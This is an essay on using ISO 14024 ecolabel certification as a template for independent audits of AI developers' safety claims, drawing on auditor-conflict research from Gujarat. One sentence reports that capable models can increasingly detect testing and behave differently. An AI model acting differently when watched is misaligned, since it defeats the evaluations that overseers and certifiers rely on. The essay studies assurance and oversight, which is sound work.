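# Ecolabel certification under ISO 14024 as a model for independent audits of AI developers' safety claims

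## What is an ecolabel, and what would a certificate for an AI safety claim be?

An ecolabel is a mark that a manufacturer may put on a product once an independent programme has found that the product meets published environmental criteria. Examples include Germany's Blue Angel, the Nordic Swan and the EU Ecolabel. ISO 14024, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets the rules for running such a programme. The current edition is *Environmental statements and programmes for products* (2026). Companies that build the most capable AI models make claims about how dangerous those models are and how well their safeguards work. Researchers and public bodies have suggested that these claims should be independently certified too.

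Both kinds of claim are hard for a buyer to check. Someone who buys paint described as "environmentally preferable" can see whether it covers the wall, but using it won't reveal what the factory released into the river. A hospital that pays for an AI model described as "safe" can judge whether the model drafts good letters, but not how hard the developer tried to make it misbehave before release, or which results the developer left out of its report. The seller knows these things but has a reason to present them favorably, so its word alone is weak evidence.

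### The argument from hidden quality

"The Market for Lemons" (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to explain what happens when buyers cannot judge quality. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will offer only the price of an average car. Owners of good cars then keep them off the market, the average gets worse, and buyers lower their offers again. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI. A company that pays for safety teams and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) cannot charge more for its product if careless rivals describe theirs in identical language. The paper cites a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is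 small, but ordinary customers are unlikely to assess these risks better than professional investors.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that developers can't solve the problem by publishing more, because disclosure puts candid companies at a disadvantage. A company that documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors information they can use against it, while a company that keeps quiet avoids that risk. Readers also cannot confirm what a company volunteers.

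*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) gives an earlier and more precise version of the argument. It defines "credence attributes" as qualities that outsiders can detect only through repeated observation or at great cost, such as whether an AI system holds up against rare threats. "Potemkin attributes" are qualities that outsiders cannot detect without inside information, such as how thoroughly the developer tested the system. A certifier can help with both because it can pool observations that no single customer could gather and inspect records that customers would not see.

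On the question of whether certification works, Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, ISO's standard for how a company manages its environmental effects. Companies with the certificate were more likely to have the required practices in place, and companies with those practices had better environmental performance. These are correlations, and companies that already performed well may have been more likely to apply. Cihon and colleagues also describe two ways certification can fail. The certificate may be false because the holder does not meet the criteria, which stricter auditing can help prevent. Or the holder may meet every criterion while the problem remains because the criteria measure the wrong things, and stricter auditing does not help with that.

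Akerlof's argument is also limited here because his car buyer suffers personally from a bad car, while much of the harm from a polluting product falls on people who never bought it. The same would be true of an AI model that helped a stranger carry out an attack. A certificate can show buyers which product is better for everyone else, but they may not care enough to choose it.

### Who makes the claim and who checks it

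Conformity assessment means showing that something meets specified requirements. People who work on it classify the participants by their interest in the sale. The supplier is the first party and the purchaser is the second, so a bank that tests an AI model before signing a contract is doing a second-party check. ISO defines a third party as a person or body recognised as independent of the parties involved, who for ecolabels are normally the supplier and the purchaser.

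ISO has separate standards for three kinds of environmental statement, and a tin of paint can carry any of them. If the maker prints "low in solvents" on the tin on its own authority, that is a self-declared claim, and ISO 14021 gives rules for wording it and backing it up. If an independent programme has checked the paint against its criteria and licensed the maker to use its mark, the tin has an ecolabel under ISO 14024. The maker may also publish an environmental product declaration under ISO 14025, a set of independently verified figures covering the paint's life cycle, from raw materials to disposal. ISO's 2019 brochure *Environmental labels* compares these declarations to nutrition labels. They give figures but do not rate the product, so a product with poor figures can still have a valid declaration.

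A developer's own safety report is closest to the self-declared claim, even when it quotes outside testers, as long as the developer decides what to print. An AI counterpart of the ecolabel would add a verdict from someone other than the developer. A counterpart of the product declaration would add verified figures but no verdict.

Several bodies share the work behind an ecolabel. The programme operator develops and maintains the scheme, choosing the product categories, setting the criteria and licensing the mark. The certifier decides, on the evidence, whether a product meets the criteria, and ISO allows the programme operator to be the certifier as well. Laboratories run tests and send in the results. Accreditation bodies confirm that the certifiers and laboratories are competent and impartial. The European Commission's *Setting EU-wide standards of environmental excellence* explains that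 the Commission and the member states manage the EU Ecolabel, while independent experts check compliance with its criteria. ISO only writes standards and does not inspect companies or award certificates, as the think tank CEPA points out in a discussion of AI standards.

### From the Blue Angel to the 2026 edition

Ecolabelling programmes had operated for two decades before ISO set international rules for them. According to the Hot or Cool Institute, the world's first government ecolabel, the Blue Angel, began in 1978 with six product groups, including spray cans free of ozone-depleting CFCs. ISO published the first edition of ISO 14024 in 1999. The Global Ecolabelling Network, the international federation of ecolabelling bodies, still quotes the 1999 definition, which describes a voluntary third-party programme that uses multiple criteria and licenses its label to products that are preferable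 overall within their category. A second edition followed in 2018 and a third in May 2026.

Older writing calls ecolabels "Type I" labels, self-declared claims "Type II" and product declarations "Type III". The 2026 edition of ISO 14024 deprecates the term "Type I environmental label". EPD International's *ISO 14025:2026 is published!* (2026) reports that the new edition of the declarations standard, published in June 2026, also removes the numbered types. The new ISO 14024 includes an annex on distinguishing its ecolabels from other environmental statements. ISO now describes this group of standards as a means of fighting greenwashing, meaning misleading or unsubstantiated environmental claims.

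### Safety claims in AI

The AI companies at issue are frontier AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a general-purpose model or system as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. A frontier developer is a company that trains such a model from scratch or significantly extends what an existing one can do. A company that only builds a product on somebody else's model does not count. Which companies count therefore changes as the technology advances, much as the set of products that deserve an ecolabel changes when the whole market gets cleaner.

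A safety claim is a developer's statement about a model's dangers or safeguards, or about the company's own safety practices. For example, "This model gives no meaningful help to someone trying to make a pathogen" is a claim about a model, while "We test every model for this before release" is a claim about the company and requires different evidence. Developers publish many of their claims in system cards, which accompany new models and describe their behaviour, their risks and the tests the company ran. Other claims appear in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangers a developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches a set threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is one such framework. Developers also make claims in reports on how they have applied their frameworks.

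Outsiders can do little to check these documents. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or lets a reader tell whether the developer softened or withheld bad findings. Some developers let outside testers see non-public material, but they negotiate each contract individually, and the public seldom sees the terms. Developers can also strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Some of the secrecy is justified, because a full account of how a safeguard works may help people who want to break it.

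### Evaluation, audit and certification

People often use "evaluation", "audit" and "certification" interchangeably. AI developers mostly use "evaluation" to mean a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, but Brundage and colleagues also include analysis of the organisations that run the models. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. Certification, in the definition that Cihon and colleagues use, is the attestation that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified criteria.

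Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards block requests for help with biological weapons. To evaluate the claim, testers might send the model several thousand such requests, some of them disguised, and find that 0.4% got through. An auditor would check whether the tested model was the one on sale, who chose the requests, and whether the company had discarded an earlier run with a worse result. If these checks found no problems, the auditor could report that the 0.4% figure was obtained honestly. Whether 0.4% is good enough is a separate decision for a certifier, who needs a threshold fixed and published in advance and the power to refuse or withdraw the certificate.

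Formal certification of this kind already exists for AI, though for a narrower purpose. In December 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, which requires companies to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions and respond when problems emerge. Private certifiers audit companies against the standard, and CEPA reports that the UK's accreditation body accredited one of them, the British Standards Institution, in January 2026. The certificate covers how a company manages its AI work but does not confirm specific claims about a particular model.

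### Who has proposed labels as a model for AI

Environmental labels come up fairly often in writing on AI policy. *Market Development* (2024), part of a report by the US government agency NTIA, cites the ENERGY STAR mark for efficient appliances and the LEED rating for green buildings as precedents for certifying AI systems, and concludes that transparency and clear metrics matter most. The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation looked at sustainability schemes alongside aviation and healthcare in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), and found that the effective schemes were transparent, adaptable and compatible across borders. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists a tool, modelled on the energy label on a fridge, that rates AI products from A to G on qualities such as privacy and robustness.

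Papakonstantinou and colleagues also take LEED as a model, and like that it gives partial credit. A building can earn a lower tier of certification without doing well on everything, and they suggest that an AI system could likewise enter at the bottom tier while its maker collects more evidence. ISO 14024 is stricter, since a product must meet all the applicable criteria to carry the label. The stricter rule seems better suited to severe risks, because good marks for transparency should not make up for a model that helps people build weapons.

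The proposal nearest to an ecolabel is the Forum on Information and Democracy's *A Voluntary Certification Mechanism for Public Interest AI* (2024). Its main model is Fairtrade, but it also lists the Blue Angel as an inspiration and notes that the German label already has criteria for software, covering energy use, hardware demands and the user's control over the program. It calls for independent certifiers accredited under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, which ISO 14024 also refers to. The proposal leaves safety and cybersecurity out of its criteria, partly to keep the label narrow and partly because practice in those fields changes constantly. It adds that involving the public in development would already bring the public interest into decisions about safety. This last argument is weak because public participation can help decide which risks are acceptable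 but cannot show whether a safeguard works.

None of this has yet produced a mark that most buyers would recognise. In a 2022 study for Microsoft, RAND Europe found that many voluntary AI labels and codes were not yet widely accepted, and warned that having too many could reduce trust. No one appears to have published a full account of what ISO 14024 would require of a body that certified frontier developers' safety claims.

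Three of the standard's rules matter most for that question. The conflict-of-interest rule requires a programme to be able to show that its funding and other ties do not compromise its impartiality, even though applicants may pay it fees. The rules on determination methods require each criterion to have an accepted test, inspection, audit or document check that shows whether a product meets it. The rule on open standard-setting requires the programme operator to let affected parties see the evidence behind the criteria and comment on it, and to respond to their comments. The rules on determination methods look the hardest to apply to AI safety claims. Cihon and colleagues wrote in 2021 that methods for verifying AI safety were still under development. Testing AI also poses a problem that testing paint does not. Papakonstantinou and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the most capable models can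 increasingly tell when they are being tested, and behave differently.

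## What does ISO 14024 require before a product gets the label?

Before any manufacturer can apply, the operator of an ecolabelling programme chooses a type of product, consults the people who have a stake in it, writes the criteria and decides how to check that products meet them. The certification decision, the licence and the later checks all depend on these choices. ISO treats the early stages as iterative, so the operator can revise a criterion if consultation or testing shows a problem with it.

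Under ISO's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission, and a note to a clause adds no requirement. Most of the 2026 wording below comes from the final proof, which ISO released in March 2026. The French version of the published edition, ISO's *Déclarations environnementales et programmes pour les produits* (2026), has the same clause headings as the proof.

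Indoor wall paint makes a convenient example to follow through the steps. The paint, its maker and all the figures are invented.

### Choosing a product category

The operator may begin with a feasibility study of the product category and its market. ISO recommends that the study cover the products' environmental impacts, the suppliers, the demand, the room for improvement and the existing law. It should also check whether data, standards and test methods are available. For paint, the operator would find out how much solvent current products contain, whether enough companies could make paint with less, and whether laboratories have an agreed way to measure solvent content.

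The 1999 edition of ISO 14024 recommended this study, according to the Oficina Nacional de Normalización's *Etiquetas y declaraciones ambientales* (2005), the certified Spanish translation that Cuba adopted as a national standard. The 2026 edition only permits the study. ISO recommends that operators consider testing while they draft the criteria, but an operator that skips the study could discover late that nobody can reliably measure what it wants to certify.

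ISO 14024 requires a written proposal for the product category, and the operator must put it out for consultation. ISO defines a product category as a group of products that can fulfil equivalent functions. Indoor wall paints belong in one category because a customer could use one in place of another, while a varnish for garden furniture would need its own category and criteria.

### Consulting the people with a stake in the label

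The rule on open standard-setting requires the operator to run "an open formal consultation mechanism" that encourages people with different opinions and expertise to take part. ISO suggests a consultation board, an advisory committee or public hearings. The process has to cover both the choice of product category and the writing of criteria, and it gives interested parties specific rights:

- adequate access to the details and sources of information that the operator used;
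- adequate time to study them;
- the chance to comment on the programme, with proper consideration of each comment and a response to it.

The operator must also take reasonable steps to reach consensus. The clause does not specify how many days count as adequate or how to settle remaining disagreements, and it gives no one a veto. A paint manufacturer that thinks the solvent limit is too strict is entitled to see the data behind it and to get an answer, but the operator doesn't have to raise the limit.

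ISO now defines an interested party as anyone who can affect the ecolabel, is affected by it, or has told the operator they believe they are. Examples include manufacturers, consumers, campaign groups, public agencies and testing laboratories. The 1999 definition covered only parties affected by the programme. The 2026 edition also includes the methods for checking and reporting on the criteria in the consultation. This is useful because the choice of test can make a limit easy or hard to meet. If the paint test measures only the vapour released in the first hour, a manufacturer could pass by using a solvent that evaporates slowly.

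The operator then has to show that it followed the procedure. The 1999 edition required the operator to publish the finished criteria with information showing that they were objective and justifiable, that methods for checking them existed, and that interested parties had been able to take part.

### Writing criteria with assessable values

Each category needs environmental criteria, which separate the better products from the rest, and function criteria, which make sure the product still does its job. Without function criteria, a programme could award its label to a nearly solvent-free paint that needs five coats. ISO requires function criteria to describe performance, so our operator might require one litre to cover eight square metres instead of specifying the ingredients.

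The criteria as a whole must be stricter than the law. ISO says that only the environmentally best products on the market should qualify for the label, and it requires the operator to adjust the criteria over time to encourage improvement. Suppose the law allows 40 grams of solvent per litre and the paints on sale contain between 4 and 38 grams. The operator might set the limit at 10 grams. If most manufacturers got below that within a few years, most paints would qualify, not just the best, and the operator would have to lower the limit.

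This makes the ecolabel a relative mark, because it identifies the preferable products in a category. If all paints are harmful, even the best one may do a fair amount of harm. Paint buyers can accept that, but a relative mark would be a poor basis for a claim about severe AI risks, since the least dangerous model on the market might still be too dangerous to release. An AI scheme would need an absolute threshold, either alongside a comparison with competitors or instead of one.

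Several other rules limit the operator's choice of criteria:

- The criteria must rest on measurable differences in environmental impact and may separate products only where the differences are significant. The operator has to take the precision of the test into account. If the solvent test is accurate to within 2 grams, it cannot show that a paint with 9 grams is better than one with 10.
- The environmental criteria must cover the most relevant impacts over the product's life cycle, and ISO advises against criteria that merely shift the burden elsewhere. Cutting the solvent in a paint achieves little if the replacement ingredient pollutes a river during manufacture.
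- Criteria should be attainable, and the operator must avoid requiring or excluding particular production methods without adequate justification.

After choosing the criteria, the operator must give each one what ISO calls "objectively assessable values". These can be minimum values, thresholds, points on a scale or a plain yes or no. The 1999 edition called for "numerical" values. The new wording also fits requirements that can't sensibly be expressed as numbers, such as whether the paint maker takes back empty tins. It would also suit some claims about AI developers, such as whether a company tested a model before releasing it, which is a yes-or-no matter that an auditor could check from records.

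The operator sets the criteria for a defined period and must review them within a set time, considering new technology, new environmental information and changes in the market. It can review them earlier if something urgent comes up. A review may leave the criteria unchanged.

### Which methods of checking come first

A criterion is of little use unless someone can find out whether a product meets it. The 1999 edition requires that the ecolabelling body be able to verify every criterion, and it recommends choosing methods in this order, as the Oficina Nacional de Normalización's translation gives it:

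1. standards from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC);
2. other internationally recognised standards;
3. regional and national standards;
4. other repeatable and reproducible methods that follow good laboratory practice;
5. evidence from the manufacturer.

The Global Ecolabelling Network's audit rules, which follow the 2018 edition, use the same order. Clause 6.6.5 of the 2026 edition is headed as a hierarchy of determination methods, but the five steps above use the wording of the earlier editions.

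The first three steps all use a published procedure that a standards body has agreed on. The fourth lets a programme use a newer or more specialised method if there is evidence that a laboratory gets about the same result when it repeats the test (repeatability) and that other laboratories do too (reproducibility). This step matters most in a field with few settled standards, because it means a certifier need not wait for ISO to publish a test.

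A manufacturer's own evidence is the least preferred option, but the order does not rule it out. Our paint programme would probably use several methods. It could specify an ISO laboratory method for solvent content and accept the manufacturer's purchase records as proof that the tins contain recycled steel. The Global Ecolabelling Network advises programmes not to treat a declaration of conformity as equal to a test or other verified data. If a programme accepts more than one kind of proof, it should be able to explain on request why they are equivalent.

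The 2026 edition adds rules about data. The operator must require data that reduce bias and uncertainty as far as practical, and must name the data sources in the criteria. It must also specify reporting formats, any data quality checks, and how long to keep the records. The operator may accept certificates from outside the programme as evidence, but it must set requirements for their reliability and make sure they cover the relevant criterion. For example, a certificate for a paint factory's environmental management would not show how much solvent is in the paint.

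The 1999 edition of ISO 14024 recommends that the operator name the test method for each criterion and check whether competent laboratories can perform it. If only the manufacturer has the equipment to run a test, the certifier must rely on the manufacturer's evidence, however good the test is.

### The conflict-of-interest rule

ISO requires programme operators to "ensure that they act impartially". Programmes must also be able to demonstrate that neither "sources of funding" nor "any other elements" create a conflict of interest. The burden of proof is therefore on the programme, so a critic does not have to show that money changed a decision.

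The phrase about other elements broadens the 1999 requirement, which said programmes must be free from undue influence but mentioned only funding as something they had to be able to account for. The new wording would also cover a certifier whose sister runs the paint company, or who hopes to work there next year. But the clause does not list such ties or specify what evidence would be enough. The Global Ecolabelling Network's audit rules are more specific, and count financial interests, personal relationships with management, dependence on fees and long-term client relationships as possible conflicts.

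A note in the ISO clause refers to the product-certification standard ISO/IEC 17065 for detail. That standard contains three safeguards that are not in the two sentences.

First, a certifier must have a mechanism for safeguarding its impartiality, usually a committee of interested parties in which no single interest dominates. If the certifier's top management disregards the committee's input, the committee has the right to act on its own, for example by informing the accreditation body.

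ISO/IEC 17065 also separates certification from consultancy. The certifier cannot design, make or sell the products it certifies, and it cannot offer consultancy to its clients. Anyone who has advised on a product, perhaps in an earlier job, must stay out of its review and certification decision for a set period. Otherwise the adviser who told our manufacturer how to reformulate its paint might later judge whether the advice had worked.

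The third safeguard is that whoever evaluates a product cannot also decide whether to certify it. If one employee visits the paint factory and goes through the laboratory reports, a colleague who took no part in that work has to review the results and make the decision. The colleague has less reason to defend a mistake in the evaluation or protect a relationship with the manufacturer.

Under these safeguards, the evaluator and the decision-maker can still work for the same organisation, and that organisation can take its fees from the companies it judges. Since the programme operator may also be the certifier, a single body can write the criteria, decide who meets them and collect the fees. The conflict clause does not strictly require compliance with ISO/IEC 17065, because the reference to it is only a note. ISO 14024's only normative reference (a document whose content counts as part of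 its requirements) is ISO 14020, the general standard for environmental statements.

A body certifying AI developers' safety claims could therefore comply with the two sentences and still have a structure that many people would distrust. Anyone borrowing the ecolabel model would do better to adopt ISO/IEC 17065 as well and make its safeguards binding.

### From application to licence

In the 2026 edition, certification starts with an application and an agreement between the applicant and the certifier. The certifier then reviews the results of tests and other checks and decides whether to certify the product. If it approves, the operator issues the licence. Earlier editions describe the duties at each stage in some detail.

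The body running the programme must obtain documentary evidence that the applicant conforms, and all the data must be of known and verifiable quality. The body also requires the applicant to commit to obeying environmental and other relevant law. Verifiers must be competent, which the Global Ecolabelling Network interprets as knowing the sector, the products, the criteria and how the programme developed them, the regulations and the relevant ISO standards. SIST's *Environmental labels and declarations* (2018), the Slovenian issue of the second edition, lists new clauses on data quality and verifier competence among that edition's main changes.

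Our manufacturer might submit a paint that an independent laboratory has measured at 8 grams of solvent per litre, with a coverage of nine square metres. Even if it passes both of those requirements, it won't get the label if it fails the one on recycled steel, because a product has to conform to all applicable criteria.

SIST confirms that under the 2018 edition, every product that meets the criteria is eligible for the label. The operator cannot turn down a paint because it dislikes the company or thinks enough paints already have licences. It grants the licence once it is satisfied that the applicant complies with the programme's general rules and the product meets its criteria, and then adds the paint to a public list. The licence allows the company to print the label on the tin but does not require it to.

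Fees can cover testing, applications, licences and administration. ISO recommends, but does not require, that fees reflect the programme's costs and stay as low as possible, and that the operator publish them and apply them equitably to everyone. One example it gives is a licence fee based on the turnover of the licensed products. At a rate of 0.1%, a manufacturer selling €3 million of labelled paint a year would pay €3,000.

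The Global Ecolabelling Network wants joining conditions to be proportionate to a company's size so that small businesses aren't shut out. Turnover fees serve this aim, since a flat fee would be much harder for a family firm to afford than for a multinational. But they also make the operator's income rise with the sales of the products it has approved, so it loses more when a large licence holder leaves than when a small one does. An operator that also acts as the certifier knows this when it makes its decisions. ISO allows an operator to hold both roles as long as the programme can demonstrate that this does not create a conflict of interest. Most of the evidence on whether such safeguards change auditors' behaviour comes from outside ecolabelling.

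The 1999 edition also requires the programme's operator to give anyone who asks the criteria, the test and verification methods, the certification procedures, the programme's funding sources and the non-confidential evidence behind an award. The operator must protect confidential information, so a rival paint maker might learn which test a paint passed but not its recipe.

### Surveillance and withdrawal

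A licence holder has to keep meeting the criteria, and much of the system relies on it to report its own changes. ISO requires the programme's general rules to make the holder tell the operator about any change to its organisation or product that would affect conformity. If our manufacturer switched suppliers and the solvent content rose to 12 grams, it would have to tell the operator. Under the 1999 edition, the operator must then make sure someone considers the effect of the change, and must require corrective action if the paint no longer complies.

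Self-reporting works badly when a company wants to hide a change or hasn't noticed it. The earlier editions therefore also require a plan for supervision and control, though the 1999 text does not set how often checks must happen. The Global Ecolabelling Network suggests that programmes consider unannounced audits and market surveillance, which could mean buying a labelled paint in a shop and testing it. It also suggests more frequent recertification where a market changes quickly. AI models change faster than most paints, so a scheme for them would need to specify what counts as a change and how soon the developer must report it.

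The general rules must also contain procedures for corrective action, for complaints and appeals, and for withdrawing the licence if the company breaks the law in production or where it sells the product. They must state any other grounds for suspending, cancelling or withdrawing a licence. ISO requires the operator to base decisions to award or withdraw licences on these rules and the product criteria, which protects companies from arbitrary treatment. The operator should therefore anticipate likely failures when it writes the rules, because it may struggle to act on misconduct they don't cover.

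Licence holders can also lose their licence for misusing the label, for example by putting it on a whole range of paints when only one has been certified. The 1999 edition requires the ecolabelling body to protect the label legally, set a clear policy on its use, and take corrective action on any departure from that policy.

When the criteria change, tins that met the old ones may still be in warehouses and shops. Under the 1999 edition, the operator is to consider how urgent the change is, how long manufacturers need to alter their production, and what should happen to products already in the supply chain. The operator should also avoid accidentally giving one manufacturer a commercial advantage.

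### Who audits the programmes?

ISO does not carry out inspections, so a programme could claim to follow ISO 14024 without anyone checking. The Global Ecolabelling Network (GEN) fills part of this gap with its own audit scheme, the Internationally Coordinated Ecolabelling System (GENICES). Programmes must pass the audit to become full members of the network. In an older statement, *GEN Position on the ISO 14024 Standard*, the central requirement was for a full member to affirm that it was "striving to comply" with the standard's guiding principles, with GENICES as a way to validate this.

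The current rules have fairly detailed safeguards against conflicts of interest. Members of the Global Ecolabelling Network's board sign a conflict declaration every year, and auditors sign one for each audit. An auditor cannot have financial, commercial or personal ties to the programme, and needs at least three years' experience with ISO 14024 or five with ISO/IEC 17065. New auditors are trainees until they have completed two audits under supervision, and a programme going through its first audit gets two auditors. The board appoints the auditors and may answer questions about the process, but the network forbids it to influence the result. Before the board announces the decision, its members without conflicts of interest check the report for conflicts and undue influence.

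To check whether a programme complies with the conflict-of-interest rule, the auditor looks at its funding sources, its rules on conflicts, its register of them and its verifiers' declarations. The evidence that the programme consults interested parties includes a sample of their comments and the programme's responses. The auditor therefore sees both the written procedures and some evidence that the programme used them.

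Full membership lasts five years. The programme must assess itself at least in the third year and undergo a new audit in the fifth. In between, it must tell the network about changes that could affect its conformity, such as auditors becoming less independent or a funding structure that gives someone influence over the criteria.

If an auditor finds a failure, the deadlines depend on how serious it is. A major failure reflects a systemic breakdown or a missing process, while a minor one might be a single file that doesn't follow an otherwise sound procedure.

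| | Major failure | Minor failure |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for correcting it | within 30 days | within 60 days |
| Progress reports | monthly | quarterly |
| Correction by a new applicant | within 12 months | within 12 months |
| Correction by an existing full member | within 90 days | on the timeline in the agreed plan |

The plan must identify the root cause and explain how the programme will prevent a repeat. The auditor approves it and later checks that it worked. If an existing full member misses a deadline for its documents, plans or progress reports, the network suspends its full membership and revokes it after another four weeks. The board can grant extra time for the correction itself. A programme that disagrees with a finding has 30 days to appeal to a committee, normally three board members without a conflict of interest.

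GENICES has clear limits as a check. The audits concentrate on documents and usually take place remotely, although the Global Ecolabelling Network's web page still describes a two-day visit to the applicant's office. Auditors examine how the programme certifies products and look at sample files, but they do not retest the products. If the laboratory that tested our paint had mismeasured the solvent, a GENICES audit would probably miss it.

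The network also calls the process a peer review by its member organisations, and auditors can gain their experience by working for another ecolabel. Auditors with this background understand the work, but they belong to a small professional community with a shared interest in the reputation of ecolabels. From 2014, the network's board chair also convened the ISO working group that was revising ISO 14024. The network is now working to align its audits with ISO/IEC 17065 and may appoint external auditors, who would need accreditation.

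## Do conflict-of-interest rules make auditors more honest?

Ecolabel programmes can charge fees to the manufacturers whose products they judge, and auditors of company accounts, factory conditions and industrial pollution are often paid by the companies they audit. Economists have compared some of these auditors' reports with independent measurements and tested a remedy for this conflict of interest in a randomised experiment.

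### How auditors come to favour their clients

An auditor has a reason to go easy on a company that hires it, pays it and can replace it, because a harsh report may lose the auditor next year's fee. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

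A factory that expects a bad report can also shop around for a lenient auditor, whose reputation then attracts other factories with something to hide. Shopping also drives down fees, because an auditor who has agreed on the result with the factory beforehand can skip the measurements and charge less than auditors who take them.

Selling other services gives an auditor more to lose by displeasing a client. Environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat also work as consultants, advising industrial plants on meeting the regulator's demands. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid about 23,000 rupees on average for an audit, while those that hired a consultant paid about 34,000 on average for the advice. An auditor who hopes to win the consulting work has a reason to keep the plant's managers happy during the audit.

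Long acquaintance can bias even an auditor who wants to be fair. Short, Toffel and Hugill argue in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016) that people tend to notice what experience has taught them to look for, so an auditor who returns to a factory may check the same things as last time and miss a new problem. The auditor may also start to see things the way the managers do. Familiarity also makes it easier for managers to apply pressure or offer a bribe.

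No single rule prevents every conflict of interest. A certifier that doesn't sell consultancy can still lose a client, and an auditor who has never met a company's managers may still want them to hire her again.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered industrial plants with a high potential for pollution to undergo a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the experiment had to hire a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

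The system already had rules to keep auditors honest. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

These rules did not work well. Plants, auditors and the regulator all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid roughly 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in their study, would cost about 40,000. At the price plants paid, many auditors were probably not taking all the required measurements.

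To check the auditors' reports, the researchers sent independent teams to measure the same pollutants at the same plants. The reports were especially inaccurate for dust from boiler chimneys. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but the independent teams found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit. The independent readings did not, which suggests that the cluster wasn't caused by plants cleaning up just enough to comply. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

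### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, and ran through the audit years 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly selected about half the plants for a reformed system, while the rest continued to hire and pay their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
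- **Payment.** Auditors received their fees from a central pool. In the first year, they got a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever they reported.
- **Re-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings, typically about ten days after the audit visit. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat. The colleges never audited plants of this type themselves, so they had no clients among them to protect.
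- **Bonuses.** In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To calculate accuracy, the researchers subtracted the re-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant. To put all the pollutants on one scale, they divided the difference by the standard deviation of the re-check readings, a measure of how widely those readings vary. They averaged the scores for water and air separately, then took the mean of the two averages. A score of zero meant that the auditor's readings matched the re-checks on average, and a score of minus one meant that the auditor had understated pollution by one standard deviation.

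The reform made false reports of compliance about 80% less common, cutting them from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. It didn't end misreporting, as the dust readings from the end of the second year show:

| Share of dust readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Independent re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The researchers found that these same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when they worked under the reformed system. The improvement therefore didn't come simply from better auditors joining the reform. A programme may gain less from screening for honest auditors than from changing what auditors are paid to do.

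Plants under the reformed system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extreme readings among the other plants account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, although they had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

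The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones. The regulator's penalties help explain why those plants responded. When its own inspectors found pollution at up to one and a half times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for readings more than ten times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly at plants that risked a severe penalty.

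Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth about $7,300. They warn that the effects might fade, for example if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors.

In the experiment, both teams could sample the same pipe or chimney using the same standard procedure, so a large and systematic gap between their results pointed to misreporting. A certifier of AI safety claims might not have this advantage, because two competent laboratories may get different results from the same AI model for innocent reasons. Re-checks would then be much less useful for catching a dishonest laboratory.

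### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the individual reforms, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. There were too few plants to test each reform separately, and the researchers doubted that some would work alone. If a central pool paid the fee but plants still chose their auditors, they could shop for lenient ones. An assigned auditor whose work nobody checked could keep the higher fee and also take a bribe. If re-checks were the only change, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency, since plants would decide whom to hire the next year.

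The timing of the changes provides some evidence of their separate effects. Reported pollution was higher under the reformed system from the start, so the first three measures had some effect before the bonuses began. It then fell during the first year, apparently because plants were cleaning up, but jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses started, with no such jump at the other plants. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more accurate, but the researchers did not assign the bonuses at random, so something else may have changed for the reformed group at the same time.

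The evidence on re-checks is weaker. After the researchers started re-checking plants under the ordinary system, auditors who had recently had a client re-checked began to report more accurately at those plants, perhaps because they realised they could be caught.

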